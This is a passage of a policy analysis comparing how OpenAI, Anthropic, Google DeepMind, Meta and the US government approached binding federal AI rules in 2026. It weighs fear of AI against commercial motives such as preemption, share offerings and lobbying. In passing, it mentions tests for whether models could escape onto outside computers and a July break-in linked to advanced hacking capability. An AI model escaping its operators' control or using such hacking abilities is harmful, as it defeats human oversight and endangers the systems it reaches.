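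OpenAI risked falling behind by pausing while rivals kept going, which suggests that it was worried about its own models. The pause is weaker evidence about why the company wanted a law, which would have put the burden of the same precautions on competitors. A company frightened by its own models would also have good reason to want that, since its precautions achieve less if others skip them. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily, The Next Web reported.

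### How the plans compare with the 2023 licensing request

The calls of 2026 sounded like a return to 2023, but the details differ a good deal.

| Clause | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may block a release | A new agency that grants and withdraws licenses | Nobody; the developer decides after a government evaluation | A government agency, directly or through the courts | Nobody at first; later a standards body whose tests a model must pass |
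| Models covered | Those above a capability threshold, well beyond the products of the day | The most capable, with thresholds still to come | Those trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Those that reach set scores on regularly updated tests |
| Which government acts | The United States, with worldwide rules to follow | Congress, overriding state laws on the same risks | Congress; states keep their powers unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals | The United States first, as a start toward international standards |
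| Outside checks | Independent audits | Yearly independent audits | A qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer | Tests by the standards body, with help from outside auditors |

OpenAI's blueprint is stricter than Altman's 2023 request in one way, because it covers the best models of the day. But it omits the most demanding part of that request, the power to block a release. Altman had also wanted models to pass a test for whether they could escape onto outside computers. The July break-in was close to that danger, so by his own earlier standard the case for pre-release approval had grown stronger.

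OpenAI may have been moving back toward it. In August Lehane told the Guardian that a national law should include a way to pause development. But his September post refers readers to the June blueprint for details of a federal law, and doesn't say who could order a company to stop. In June OpenAI had said plainly that the center should not be able to halt a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the companies' positions in November and found that OpenAI's main policy statements didn't address the question.

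Anthropic's proposals moved furthest from its 2024 position. It had opposed letting California act against an inadequate safety plan before any harm occurred, but now it proposed letting an agency stop a release based on a risk assessment. The framework still gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

As in 2023, Google's position depended on who was speaking. Hassabis wanted to require models to pass a test. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, the company's policy paper proposes that developers certify their own models to a supervised industry body, and it avoids giving the government discretion to block models.

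Pielemeier and colleagues still used the 2023 licensing plan as Microsoft's position, although Brad Smith had argued against pre-approval in 2025. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected pre-release review and wrote that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. He proposed giving the government access to partly trained models instead.

### Incentives in the same months

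By the summer of 2026, AI companies faced restrictions even without federal rules. California's law was in force, and New York had adopted its own. Illinois had passed the first state law requiring outside safety auditors, according to a California Senate press release. The Trump administration had also started to restrict particular models without a settled procedure. Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier firms had told Politico this approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

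This changes the arithmetic of endorsing a rule, because C, the cost of a rule, has to be measured against what would happen without it. Suppose a federal law would cost a company 100, an endorsement would raise the law's chances by 50 percentage points, and the company would gain 30 in reputation by endorsing it. Ignoring any benefit from lower risk, the company opposes the law, since the expected cost of 50 exceeds 30. Now suppose that state laws and improvised federal controls would cost it 80 anyway, and that the new law would replace them. The extra cost falls to 20 and the expected cost to 10, so the company endorses the law without having become any more afraid of AI. (These numbers are invented.)

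A company's position on preemption can indicate its motives, because preemption would allow federal rules to replace state laws. Khan warns that Congress could pass the preemption clause quickly while the center's tests took years to develop, leaving state laws void before the federal system worked. Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws unless it first enacted a rigorous federal regime, and then only on the specific matters that regime covered. A company that mainly wanted to escape state laws wouldn't have proposed that, but OpenAI's blueprint doesn't rule out that motive.

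Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed its plans on June 1, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially but hadn't decided on timing, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Investors like predictable rules and dislike scandals, so they would favor a federal standard, but they are unlikely to welcome an agency that can keep a company's main product off the market. The share offerings therefore fit OpenAI's blueprint better than they fit Amodei's essay, which he published nine days after Anthropic's disclosure.

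The charge that rules would protect leading AI companies from competition also returned. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's request to California could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, though he also said the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

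SB 53's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so tougher monitoring rules wouldn't immediately hurt a small startup. The burden would come as a company approached the frontier. Khan compares audits and evaluations at that stage to a tollbooth. Hassabis's plan could also keep foreign models out of the American market if they failed the test or never took it, which might improve safety and would certainly benefit Google.

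Axios reported that OpenAI had been collecting policy proposals since August to release right after the November midterms and "get in sync with the new Washington". They included "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. Lehane said the company's urgency was a response to rapidly advancing capabilities. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI held the proposals until after the election. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made strict federal rules more likely and open opposition to them less attractive.

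OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, meanwhile kept funding opposition to state AI laws. He and his wife pledged another $25 million for 2026 to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Attack of the Fanboy, citing WIRED. The group had $31.5 million left at the end of June, Axios reported. Alex Bores, one of its early targets, lost his primary for Congress. OpenAI has since said it supports the New York law Bores wrote.

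Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions are consistent if OpenAI cares about who writes the rules. That fits the blueprint's request for preemption and the plan for the center to develop its measurements with the companies it evaluates. It fits the September post less well, because OpenAI endorsed bills there that it had previously declined to support. The money Brockman pledged is his own, and he pledged it before the break-in could have changed his mind. Withdrawing it would be a costly signal.

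Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was less patient with the industry, writing in the Guardian that "you can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," as The Next Web reported. His criticism holds whatever the companies believed, because they had helped create the lack of rules they were now calling dangerous.

### What the US government said and did

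The Trump administration changed its conduct more than its message. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on frontier models after inviting executives to the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump thus expressly declined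 to use it to create the kind of licensing requirement Altman had asked for in 2023.

Ten days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its newest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The administration then intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reported that officials still resisted "an FDA for AI" in public but admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

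This is some of the better evidence from 2026 that new information can change policy. The president was the same, his stated philosophy opposed such controls, and the controls addressed the specific danger that Mythos had revealed. The order covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, so the administration wasn't acting on a broader fear of AI. But fear of being blamed for a major cyberattack would also have been enough to make it act.

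The Trump administration's language about risk softened later in the year. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Until the two governments say what the guardrails are, the remark commits them to nothing, much like the Bletchley Declaration.

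### Observations that separate the explanations

A call for mandatory national rules is consistent with nearly every explanation of how companies acted in 2026. A company would make one if it feared AI, but also if it wanted to replace state laws, please the incoming Democrats or reassure investors. Three rival executives made similar calls within weeks, but that is weaker evidence of their motives than it seems, because they had seen the same Mythos results and faced the same administration.

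Differences between the companies are more useful evidence. Meta faced the same elections and, according to Axios, was trying to improve its relations with Democrats, but Zuckerberg rejected pre-release review, so political pressure alone didn't produce support for it. Anthropic was subject to the same state laws as OpenAI and was also planning to sell shares, but it proposed a power to block releases and protection for state laws, both of which OpenAI's blueprint left out. Amodei's beliefs could plausibly explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's interest in its reputation for caution.

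For OpenAI, the evidence supports two explanations. Lehane's posts changed between July and September, soon after a serious incident, and the company accepted delays to its own research. Both are more likely if its leaders had become more worried. The June blueprint, with its preemption clause and an evaluator that can't refuse approval, is what one would expect from a company that wanted a predictable law with few burdens. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI could have been seeking light rules in June and become alarmed in July.

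OpenAI's return to binding rules is also evidence about why it had moved away from them. In 2025 Altman said he had given up on a licensing agency after learning how government works. Nothing in 2026 made the federal government look more competent, and the companies complained about its improvised controls. If doubts about government had been his main reason, he should still have been wary of giving it a large role. The blueprint is partly consistent with such doubts, because it gives officials no power to block and lets developers proceed when officials are slow. But OpenAI was also asking a small federal office to evaluate every leading model, which would require much of the expertise Altman had doubted Washington could supply.
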